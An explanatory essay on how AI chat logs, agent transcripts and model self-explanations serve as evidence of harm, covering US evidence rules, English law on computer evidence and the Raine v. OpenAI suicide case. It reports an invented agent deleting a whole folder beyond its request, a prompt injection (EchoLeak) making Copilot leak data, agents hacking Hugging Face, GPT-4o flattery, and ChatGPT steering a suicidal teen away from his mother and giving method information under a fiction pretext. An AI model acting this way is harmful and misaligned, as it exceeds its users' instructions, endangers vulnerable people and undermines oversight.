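# Conversation logs and AI models' accounts of themselves as evidence in investigations of harm

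## What records does an AI system leave, and what counts as a model explaining itself?

When an AI system is linked to a death, an attack or a financial loss, investigators can examine the stored record of what the system did and the system's own explanation of why. A chatbot's record is a conversation log, which contains the user's messages, the model's replies, and any data the company keeps about the time, account and model version. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by operating other software. Its record is a transcript of one run, which contains the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, its tool calls (instructions that make other software act, such as by running a command or sending a message) and their results. The system's explanation is harder to classify. Current models explain their conduct fluently when asked, and many write out reasoning before they act, but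 a fluent explanation may not match the process that produced the behaviour.

### An invented case

Suppose an online file storage company offers an AI agent that tidies customers' accounts, using a model it rents access to from an AI developer. The customer is the user, and the storage company is the operator. On Monday, a customer asks the agent to clear out the old drafts in the Harbour project folder. The agent lists the folder's contents, writes some reasoning, and runs a command that deletes the whole folder, including signed contracts. On Tuesday, the customer asks in the same chat why this happened. The model answers that it misread "old drafts" as meaning the whole folder.

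That may be right, but suppose also that the storage company's hidden instructions tell the agent to free up space whenever an account nears its limit, as this one had. A note saved from a chat in the spring reads "prefers whole folders removed". The tool that listed the folder returned only the first fifty file names, all of them drafts. Any of these could have led to the deletion, and none of them appears on the customer's screen.

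Real agents have done comparable damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions one that had remote access to a user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The pick is usually random, weighted by those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, and that chance plays a part at any higher setting. The model might therefore have removed only the drafts if it had been given the same request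 on another evening.

Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of operations can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so a reply can depend on how busy the service was. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the number and version of the processors also affect the output. They also found that in reasoning models, a tiny rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before or while it answers or acts.

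All this complicates a replay, in which investigators run the same model again on the recorded input to see whether the behaviour recurs. One run proves little, and outsiders cannot always reduce the randomness. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a technical guide to the company's Claude models, the current ones reject any change to the default temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Providers can also replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, so investigators may test the wrong model if the incident record omits the exact version.

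The text that goes into the model is also much longer than the chat on the screen. A model retains nothing of a conversation between calls, so the surrounding software must resend the context each time. On Anthropic's programming interface, each request includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see), the tools, the earlier messages and the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form. It also includes saved memory and tool results if the product uses them. In the storage case, the customer typed about ten words, but the model may have received several thousand.

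### The records and who holds them

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, use "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates, from prompts and reasoning to terminal commands and error codes. Ezell and colleagues add documentation of the system and its tools. Applied to the storage case, and with memory, safety flags, review notes and account data included, the inventory looks like this:

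| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | The customer's exact request and its time | Operator; often the customer; the developer for a limited period |
| Model replies | What the model told the customer before and after the deletion | As for user messages |
| System prompt | The standing order to free up space | Operator |
| Saved memory | The note about removing whole folders | Whichever company runs the memory feature |
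| Model version and sampling settings | Which model ran, and how much chance entered into its output | Operator for the settings it sent; developer for the exact version and its changes |
| Tool calls and results | The delete command, and the fifty file names that came back before it | Operator; the tool's provider |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning the model wrote before the command | Developer; the operator often has a summary or nothing |
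| Safety-classifier flags | That an automatic check picked out the run | Developer; the operator, if it receives alerts or runs its own checks |
| Human review notes | What a reviewer saw and decided, and when the company knew | The reviewer's employer |
| Account data | Whose account made the request, and with what permissions | Operator for the customer's account; developer for the operator's |

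The less visible records can change how the visible ones should be read. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues report xAI's explanation that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A user's copy of such a chat would contain the strange reply but not its cause. Tool results can have the same effect. Dubois and colleagues describe a safety test, AgentHarm, in which error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers discovered this only later.

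Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep not only the commands an agent gives a tool but also details of the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Without a list of what the Harbour folder held on Monday afternoon, the delete command proves that the folder was deleted but not what the customer lost.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* system checks agents' reasoning and actions, and raises a safety flag when someone should review the actions. A flag does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. The check runs alongside the agent's work, so an agent could delete a folder before any alert arrives, and the alert gives at most a category of concern. OpenAI tells operators to preserve the request identifiers, tool calls and their own application records because the alerts are not a complete audit history.

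No single party is likely to hold everything in the table. By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for business users of its programming interface for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is needed to protect against harm. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of safety classifiers. An outside service that the agent contacts keeps data under its own policy. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, OpenAI promises some approved customers that it does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). If the storage company had such an arrangement, its own logs might hold the only copy of Monday's exchange. OpenAI might still be able to confirm that a request took place, because it treats account, billing and usage data separately from customer content.

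When the developer holds the important material, outsiders may have to go to it for access. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to form their own view of what the agents had done (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### Three kinds of self-explanation

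A self-explanation is any statement by a model about why it did something. The storage case could produce three, which differ in when the model wrote them and what its input contained at the time.

**Reasoning written while acting.** On Monday evening the model wrote a chain of thought between receiving the file list and issuing the delete command. Because this text came before the command, it could have influenced it, which no later statement can. Whether written reasoning reflects the real causes of an action is a separate and much-studied problem. Outsiders seldom see this reasoning. Anthropic's interface never returns the raw chain of thought. It returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default on newer models, an empty field. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers optional summaries. Saving the session files locally does not solve the problem. McCanna,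 in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes opening files that a Claude coding agent had saved and finding, in place of the reasoning, a long encrypted signature to which Anthropic holds the key.

So an operator who presents "the model's reasoning" in a dispute may well be presenting another model's paraphrase of it. Recent Claude models can also write short progress notes between tool calls. Under one display setting, these notes look the same as summarized reasoning, although the model wrote them for the person watching.

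**An answer later in the same session.** The model's answer to the customer's question on Tuesday was an after-the-fact account. It was linked to Monday's events only by text that the software supplied again (the request, the command and its result). That text may or may not have included Monday's reasoning. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it when it is available. A field in each response shows which mode applied. Recent Claude models also keep earlier reasoning, but a change of model partway through can drop it. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, for instance. Before crediting "I misread the instruction", an investigator should find out whether the model had Monday's reasoning in its input or only the visible exchange. Several Claude models may also decline requests that try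 to draw their internal reasoning into a reply. Such a refusal is a safeguard and is not evidence about the deletion.

**An answer from a fresh session or another copy.** The storage company's engineers might open a new session, paste in the log and ask the same model, or its successor, what went wrong. The pasted text is this copy's only connection to Monday's run. Its answer may be a shrewd reading of that text, but an outside engineer could offer the same kind of reading. If the company's engineers leave out the system prompt, the model cannot consider the order to free up space. If this answer agreed with Tuesday's, that would add little evidence, since both could be based on the same few lines of chat.

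### What an investigator has to find out

"What happened" is usually the easiest question. In the storage case the transcript gives the command, the time and the result.

Establishing why the model did it is much harder. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into system factors, such as training and the system prompt; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the available information; and cognitive errors, meaning observable failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out. They do not assume that a model thinks as a person does. The answer "I misread the instruction" describes a cognitive error, a failure to understand. The order to free up space is a system factor, and the shortened file list is a contextual one. Because cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, the model's answer could be true and still omit what needs fixing.

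EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows the gap between these two questions. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need Copilot's detailed logs and reasoning. Even inside access may not be enough. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could only hypothesize that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly.

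Whether the model's action caused the harm depends largely on facts outside the transcript. If the contracts survive in a backup, or the customer's deal had collapsed the week before, the agent deleted the files without causing the loss at issue. Who is responsible depends on law and contract as well as on facts such as how the customer worded the request, why the storage company let an agent delete folders without confirmation, and what the developer knew about the model's reliability.

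If the dispute reaches a court, four terms from the law of evidence matter. Authentication means showing that a piece of evidence is what the party offering it says it is, for instance that this transcript is the record of Monday's run. Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove its truth. Admissibility is whether the court may consider the evidence at all. Weight is how much the evidence should count once the court has admitted it.

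## How do courts treat records made by computers?

Suppose the customer who lost the signed contracts sues the storage company in a US federal court and wants to show the jury Monday's exchange with the agent. The Federal Rules of Evidence have no rule specifically for chatbot logs, so the judge would apply the same tests to this log as to an email, a bank record or a laboratory printout. A log can pass one of these tests and fail another.

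### Getting the log into evidence

A record must first be relevant, which is seldom hard to show. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The wording of the customer's request easily qualifies, because the dispute is about whether the agent went beyond it. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 when the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 403 might protect the customer if the company tried to introduce two years of private, unrelated chats.

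The next requirement is authentication. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the log is genuine, so the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could make that finding. On most other preliminary questions, the judge must find the point more likely than not, as the papers for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026) explain, so authentication is a comparatively low bar.

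The customer could authenticate the chat by testifying that a printout shows it as it appeared on the screen. Rule 901(b)(1) allows any witness with knowledge to do this. But the customer never saw the tool calls or the list of fifty file names, so an engineer would probably have to explain how the company's servers recorded them. Rule 901(b)(9) allows authentication by "evidence describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result".

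The relevant process depends on what the chat log is meant to prove, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. A customer who only wants to prove what the agent wrote needs evidence about the software that captured and stored the text. That evidence doesn't establish that the reply was true, since an accurate log can contain a false reply. Anyone who wants the jury to believe the reply needs evidence about the model itself, and showing that a language model "produces an accurate result" is far harder. A federal court in New York drew a similar distinction between data and algorithm in *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021). According to a *Texas Law Review* essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), the court suggested that authenticating an algorithm's output would require an expert report, but authenticating the underlying data would not.

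Since 2017, a party has often been able to avoid calling the engineer to testify. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can instead certify in writing that an electronic system generated the record and gives accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), the certificate states that copied data match the original, usually because the two have the same hash, a string of characters that an algorithm computes from a file's contents. Changing one letter of the log would almost certainly change its hash, so a matching hash is good evidence that nobody altered the copy. It doesn't show that the original was complete, because if the storage company's software never saved the system prompt, a perfect copy of its log will lack it too.

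The party using a certificate must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record. The certificate deals only with authenticity, so the other side can still object that the record is hearsay. Courts also read certificates closely. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a Mississippi federal court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that collected the data. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform. The court declined to admit them all before trial and found that the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. A developer's form letter stating that the attached file is a true copy from its servers could be rejected for the same reason if the party offering the file relies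 on how the system generated it.

The low bar for authentication is more worrying when convincing fakes are easy to make. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for deepfakes but had not approved it by May 2026. Under the draft, the party alleging a fake would first have to produce evidence sufficient to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic.

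### Which parts of a log are hearsay?

Under Rule 801, only a person can make a hearsay statement. Courts distrust a person's out-of-court statements because nobody can cross-examine the speaker about what they saw, remembered or had reason to lie about. Appellate courts have reasoned that a machine's raw output contains no such statement.

The leading decision is *United States v. Washington*, from the Fourth Circuit in 2007. Prosecutors accused a driver of being under the influence of alcohol and the drug PCP. Laboratory technicians ran the driver's blood through a gas chromatograph, but only their supervisor testified, using the printed data. The majority held that the data came from the machine and were not statements by the technicians, so there was no hearsay and no breach of the driver's constitutional right to confront witnesses. One judge dissented because the results depended on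 technicians whom the defence could not question.

Eight years later the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to software in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*. The defendant, charged with illegally re-entering the United States, said that border agents had made the arrest on the Mexican side. The prosecution used a Google Earth satellite image with a marker, labelled with GPS coordinates, on the US side of the border. The court explained that the marker would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. But the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates, so no person had asserted anything. The court treated possible faults in the program as a question of authentication. If the defendant had objected on that ground, the prosecution would have had to establish that Google Earth was reliable and accurate.

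A chat log falls on both sides of this line because people wrote part of it and a model wrote the rest. Even the user's messages are not always hearsay. An instruction such as "Clear out the old drafts" is not hearsay because it asserts nothing that could be true or false. The message "my brother hit me last night" is hearsay if a party offers it to prove the assault, but not if the user's family offers it to prove that the chatbot had received a warning. If the user is a party to the case, the opposing side can generally use the user's messages against them. If the user has died, messages about what they felt or intended at the time may be admitted under Rule 803(3), the hearsay exception for a person's existing state of mind, but that exception generally does not cover their memories of earlier events.

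The hearsay exception for business records does not make users' messages admissible as proof of what they say just because the company stores them in the ordinary course of business. The exception covers what the company's own people and systems recorded, and it does not extend to the truth of what a user typed.

The model's replies are machine output, so on the reasoning in *Washington* they are not hearsay. How a party can use them still depends on what it wants to prove. If a chatbot tells a user that a dose of medicine is safe, the user's family can offer the reply to prove that the chatbot gave this advice, and the log is close to the best possible evidence of that. The hearsay rule would not exclude the reply even if a human adviser had written it, since the family claims that the advice was false. If the company offers the reply to prove that the dose was safe, the jury has to rely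 on the chatbot being right. The hearsay rule may still not exclude the reply, but only because a model is not a person, which does not make the reply reliable. Protection against unreliable replies therefore has to come from rules about reliability, and the proposed Rule 707 would add one for AI output offered without an expert.

These precedents may not apply easily to language models. A chromatograph measures a blood sample and Google Earth plots coordinates, while a model composes sentences, sometimes from what other people have written. In the storage case, the saved note "prefers whole folders removed" might paraphrase something the customer typed in the spring. If the company used the note to prove the customer's preference, it would be relying on a human statement inside a machine-made one, and a court could require a separate answer to the hearsay objection for the customer's statement.

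An analyst's report on what a conversation log means is a person's statement. Criminal cases add a further limit because, according to the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* that prosecutors cannot introduce a testimonial forensic report through an expert who took no part in making it.

### When one side offers only part of the chat

Parties tend to show only the pages that help them. The storage company might put in Monday's request and leave out Tuesday's conversation, or the customer might offer three screenshots from a chat of three hundred messages. When one side introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the other side insist that the jury hear, at the same time, any other part or any other statement that in fairness belongs with it. A 2023 amendment allows this even over a hearsay objection.

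Under Rule 106's fairness test, the customer would have to show that the missing material corrects a misleading impression, so the rule does not automatically bring in the whole account history. A judge would also have to decide how the rule applies to a system prompt or a list of files. The definition of a statement as something a person asserts governs only the hearsay rules, so it does not settle whether Rule 106 covers machine output. The rule applies in the courtroom, so a customer who does not have the system prompt must obtain it through disclosure before asking the judge to have it read out.

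### What the cases show about Rule 901(b)(9)

Parties seldom rely on Rule 901(b)(9) to authenticate computer evidence, at least in cases that lead to a written opinion, even though it seems the natural rule to use. The *Texas Law Review* essay searched the databases Westlaw and Lexis for "901(b)(9)" in federal opinions issued between January 1, 2020 and April 1, 2026, and found nineteen that discussed authentication under the rule. Twelve were civil and seven criminal. Sixteen came from district courts and three from courts of appeals. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in twelve of the nineteen and inadmissible in the other seven.

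The party offering the evidence had used Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the nineteen cases. The judge brought up the rule in ten and the opponent in eight, frequently to argue that the offering party should have used it. The evidence was still admissible or potentially admissible in ten of the seventeen cases where the offering party relied on something else. The usual alternative was a witness with knowledge, which thirteen of the nineteen opinions mentioned. Five mentioned self-authentication, which includes the two kinds of certificate for electronic records.

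The numbers are small because, as the essay acknowledges, a judge who admits a routine printout without argument writes no opinion. The sample therefore shows what lawyers dispute, but not how often courts admit computer records. It also offers no direct precedent for a chatbot. The nineteen cases concerned evidence such as phone contents, GPS data, emails, banking records and an Apple AirTag hidden in the post. AI played a part in the evidence only in *Gogic*, where someone had allegedly used it to decrypt and organise the messages.

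The essay is mainly about a complaint by the law professor Edward Imwinkelried, who wants Rule 901(b)(9) repealed. The other examples in Rule 901(b) describe ways to authenticate a particular item, such as a letter or a recording. Rule 901(b)(9) instead requires proof that the system producing the items is accurate. In his view, the rule combines two questions. The first is whether the data came from the AirTag. This is a question of authenticity, and needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it did. The second is whether the AirTag was right about where the parcel was. This is a question of reliability, which for scientific methods falls under the stricter Rule 702 on expert testimony.

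Courts sometimes confuse a record's authenticity with its accuracy. In one Louisiana case about screenshots of a roof, the court drew on the Ninth Circuit's demand for proof that Google Earth was reliable and accurate, although authentication should have required only proof that the images came from Google Earth. In the AirTag case, *United States v. Gafford* (2025), the Eighth Circuit considered whether a witness had demonstrated the device's accuracy, and accepted testimony from someone who did not know how it worked inside. A chat log would invite the same confusion. An opponent could attack the log's authenticity by pointing out that the model makes things up, although that is a good reason to doubt only the truth of the replies.

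The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, agrees that the accuracy requirement is in the wrong place but advised against repeal. He worried about simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors, which parties may authenticate under this rule. Nearly all of the disputes in the study involved more complicated devices, so the concern may be smaller than Capra supposed, though uncontested evidence from scales would not appear in the study's search. The essay still suggests that the rule should perhaps stay for now. A layperson can sometimes introduce data from a phone or a server without an expert, and the revised proposal for Rule 707 would cover only AI output, so the misplaced requirement may be the only check on the accuracy of ordinary server logs. The same seems true of agent transcripts, since much of what they contain, such as times, commands and file lists, comes from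 ordinary software rather than from the model.

### England and Wales: presuming that the computer worked

English criminal courts once required proof that a computer had been working, but now they presume that it was. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the law again, sets out the history. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a document produced by a computer was inadmissible as evidence of its contents unless the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document.

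The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. Parliament did so in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Since 2000 the courts have applied a common-law presumption that the computer was operating correctly. A defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may not have been working properly, and the side relying on the evidence must then prove that it was.

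For a chat log, the presumption helps to show that the service recorded the reply. It gives no real support to what the reply asserted, because a language model can invent a legal case or a dose while running exactly as its developer intended.

The Post Office prosecutions depended on the accuracy of computer records. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls at branches run by self-employed managers called sub-postmasters. The Post Office treated the missing money as stolen and brought many of the prosecutions itself. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that the system was at fault. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2019 a High Court judge, ruling on a claim by some 550 sub-postmasters, found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39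 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

The presumption had left sub-postmasters to find the fault, though they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to locate errors in the system, as the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out. Fujitsu held the records of known errors, so a defendant could say that the figures were wrong but needed evidence from the other side's files to show why the computer might be wrong. Anyone who disputes a developer's log of their conversations would face much the same difficulty, because the developer holds the records of outages, dropped messages and software changes.

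Campaigners in the House of Lords tried to change the law in 2026. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, arguing that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A narrower amendment in March would have abolished the presumption but let in computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

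The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, gave the government's answer in a debate on 10 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). She said that an estimated 90 per cent of criminal cases involve computer evidence for the prosecution, most of it uncontroversial, such as CCTV footage or emergency department notes. Without the presumption, she argued, prosecutors would have to prove in every case that the device had worked, and good defence lawyers would insist on it. Her hardest example was a rape prosecution that relies on social media messages. The platform is probably abroad, and British police cannot compel it to provide a statement that its systems were working, so some prosecutions might become impossible.

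This is a strong argument against restoring section 69 for everything, but a weaker defence of the present rule in cases that depend on one contested system. Levitt pointed out that once a defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was accurate. That does not answer Baroness Kidron's earlier question of how a person can raise such an issue without proper access to the system. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, would make developers and prosecutors responsible for showing that a system is reliable. In its submission, the project also asks prosecutors to acknowledge that the errors of probabilistic technology can be important evidence for the defence. This second proposal would suit language models well.

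The call for evidence had closed in April 2025 without producing agreement. According to Levitt, respondents differed even on whether there was a problem. Some blamed the Horizon convictions mainly on prosecutors who withheld information, and experts who wanted reform could not agree on a definition of computer evidence. Blaming the prosecutors is compatible with blaming the presumption, since withholding the error records did so much damage partly because the defence had to give reasons to doubt the system. The government decided against a statute and would instead invite the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the binding rules for criminal courts, to require better disclosure and other safeguards where computer evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, leaving the presumption in place.

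The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee soon took the matter up, and its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft amendments, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts look narrower than what the minister promised, since their stated aim on the *1 May 2026 agenda* is to encourage compliance with existing admissibility conditions. One of those, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires the side offering a machine's representation of fact to prove that any information from a person on which its accuracy depends was accurate. The committee signed the next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, in June, and most of them took effect on 5 October. They left the hearsay rules in Part 20 unchanged.

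Any later reform will have to decide how to classify conversations with chatbots. The Ministry of Justice proposed to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not what a device merely records, such as texts, emails and social media posts between people. Under that division, the new safeguards would probably cover a chatbot's replies but not the defendant's messages to it, although both come from the same file. The proposals also cover only criminal trials. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, asked in March whether the civil courts would follow. Levitt offered to discuss it but said it was outside the bill's scope.

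## What can a conversation log prove about a harm?

A complete conversation log is excellent evidence of what a user typed, what the model replied, and when. It also shows which text reached the company's servers, and so what its safety systems could have examined. But a lawsuit over a death or an attack usually also depends on what the user was thinking, what else was happening in the user's life, and whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot. A log is much weaker evidence of these things. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case in San Francisco Superior Court, the family and the company draw opposite conclusions from the same log.

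### The log in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His father looked through Adam's phone for clues in his text messages or social media. He found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, according to a *New York Times* story that the AI Incident Database reposted. Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025.

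The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, quotes the log at length, but its interpretation of the log is an allegation. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. By late fall he was writing about loneliness and an absence of feeling, and in December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. In March 2025 he told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts and wrote that nobody else knew of them. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT replied that it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. When he then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it. Shortly before his death, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods,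 including in their last conversation.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes its claim that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to the filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it, and that in his last weeks he told it he had repeatedly reached out to people who ignored him. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports its claim that he had disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called the filing disturbing and said it faulted Adam for using ChatGPT in the way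 it was programmed to act.

### How one log supports both accounts

Both sides could be describing the log accurately. OpenAI counts the times ChatGPT suggested getting help, and the family acknowledges in its complaint that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and gently suggested reaching out for help when Adam announced that he intended to die. The family objects that ChatGPT then kept the conversation going and often answered his question, and it quotes those replies.

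Some messages help both sides. In one, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI can use the second statement as evidence of a risk that existed years before ChatGPT did. The family relies on ChatGPT's reply, because the part they quote offers help with the letter and does not direct Adam to anyone else. In another message, Adam wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. His message fits OpenAI's account of ignored cries for help, while ChatGPT's reply that he was not invisible to it fits the family's claim that it came between Adam and the people around him.

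The log proves that Adam wrote these things. It is poor evidence of whether his mother saw the injury, and she could testify about that herself. His statement that he was suicidal at 11 may well be true, but it is a teenager's recollection typed during a crisis. Medical and school records, or testimony from people who knew him at that age, would be better evidence.

OpenAI's claim that Adam disguised his intentions depends on his state of mind. In one exchange, ChatGPT at first held back and gave crisis resources. According to the complaint, it also suggested fiction writing as a possible reason for asking, and added that it was there for him if the reasons were personal. Adam replied that he was building a character, and ChatGPT then answered the question. An excerpt starting with Adam's reply would look like deception because it would omit ChatGPT's suggestion. The order of the messages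 supports the family's account that ChatGPT raised the idea first, but it cannot establish whether Adam meant to deceive ChatGPT or simply took up an excuse it had offered.

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT recognised what Adam intended, and cites the words "I know what you're asking" from a reply in the last conversation. The log proves that the model produced that sentence, but it cannot show whether the sentence accurately described anything inside the model.

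### What the counts leave out

OpenAI counted more than 100 directions to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". *The Washington Post* analysed account data from the family's lawyers and found 74 warnings against suicide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*. Both numbers may be right, because OpenAI's total could include a suggestion to talk to a relative that wasn't a warning against suicide.

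The same care applies to the family's numbers. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. But a chatbot's replies are often much longer than the messages they answer, and a reply that names a suicide helpline mentions suicide. The 1,275 mentions probably include some of the warnings that OpenAI relies on.

Totals also don't show when the warnings came. According to the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The *Post*'s count of warnings works out to about one for every five flagged messages, and OpenAI's count to more than one for every four. Neither ratio shows whether ChatGPT gave the warnings in response to those messages. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, so the log would be far worse for OpenAI if most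 of the warnings came in December than if they increased at the same rate as the flagged messages.

There is some reason to suspect that ChatGPT's replies did not keep pace with the flagged messages. The complaint quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. According to the post, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that went against its safeguards. A useful analysis would list every flagged message in order, with ChatGPT's next reply beside it. It would also separate replies that gave only a helpline number from those that gave the number and then the requested information.

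Families in other cases have started counting words too. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports that the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, said "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The count suggests a preoccupation, but only the log can show whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced the words and who kept returning to them.

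### What the excerpts leave out

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family's original complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats. The complaint had to be selective because Adam and ChatGPT had thousands of chats. The cuts matter if they change how a passage reads, and a few in the amended complaint do.

In the exchange about a fictional character, the complaint replaces ChatGPT's first response with a bracketed note that ChatGPT initially resisted and provided crisis resources, then quotes the answer that followed. Readers see the harmful reply in ChatGPT's own words but cannot judge how strong the earlier warning was. The complaint's introduction also quotes a sentence from the last conversation and ends it with a full stop, although the fuller version fifteen pages later continues "but only under the right conditions". This qualification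 hardly makes the reply acceptable, but readers of the introduction would not know about it.

The complaint also gives two dates for the exchange about Adam's parents. Its introduction puts the exchange five days before his death, while the detailed account puts it in the early hours of April 10, the day before he died. The log's timestamp should show which is right. The date matters because a jury may give more weight to a reply that Adam read the day before his death.

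OpenAI also chose what to make public. It quoted little from the chats in its public filing and gave the transcripts to the court under seal, citing their sensitivity. People who followed the news that November therefore saw long passages chosen by the family and a total from OpenAI. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. At a trial, the completeness rule would help either side put a misleading excerpt back into context, but a jury is unlikely to read thousands of chats, so both sides will still have to choose excerpts.

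### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, but it need not have been the only cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not defeat the family's case by themselves. A bad reply may also do the most harm to someone who is already at risk. But conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so OpenAI's evidence about the earlier years is important.

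The log records only what happened. A replay could show how a different version of the model would have answered Adam, but not what he would have done after reading that answer.

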